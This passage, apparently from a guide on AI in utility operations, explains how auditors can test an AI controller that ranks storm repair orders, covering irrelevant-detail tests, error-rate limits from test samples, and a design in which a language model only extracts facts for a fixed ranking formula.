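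Other tests change details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the reports, the name of the neighbourhood or the language a caller used. If the repair order changes, something outside the statement is affecting it. Auditors should run each case several times, because a model can give different answers to the same question. They should also include cases that the statement doesn't settle. If the controller always favours one kind of district in these cases, the approving body can decide whether it agrees and add a rule.

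If a controller makes no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would mean about ten bad decisions in a storm that requires 1,000 decisions. Even this estimate assumes the next storm resembles the test cases. A utility should therefore run a new controller alongside its dispatchers for a season before letting it act, and repeat the tests whenever the vendor updates the model.

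A safer design keeps the learned system out of the final ranking. A language model could extract facts from callers' messages, such as the location of a fallen wire or whether someone relies on oxygen, and a fixed formula could rank the repairs. Auditors could check the formula exactly. The model could still affect the order by missing a fact, for example when a caller writes "Mum's machine is beeping" without mentioning oxygen or a battery. The utility could measure how often this happens by testing the model on past messages whose meaning staff have confirmed with the caller.
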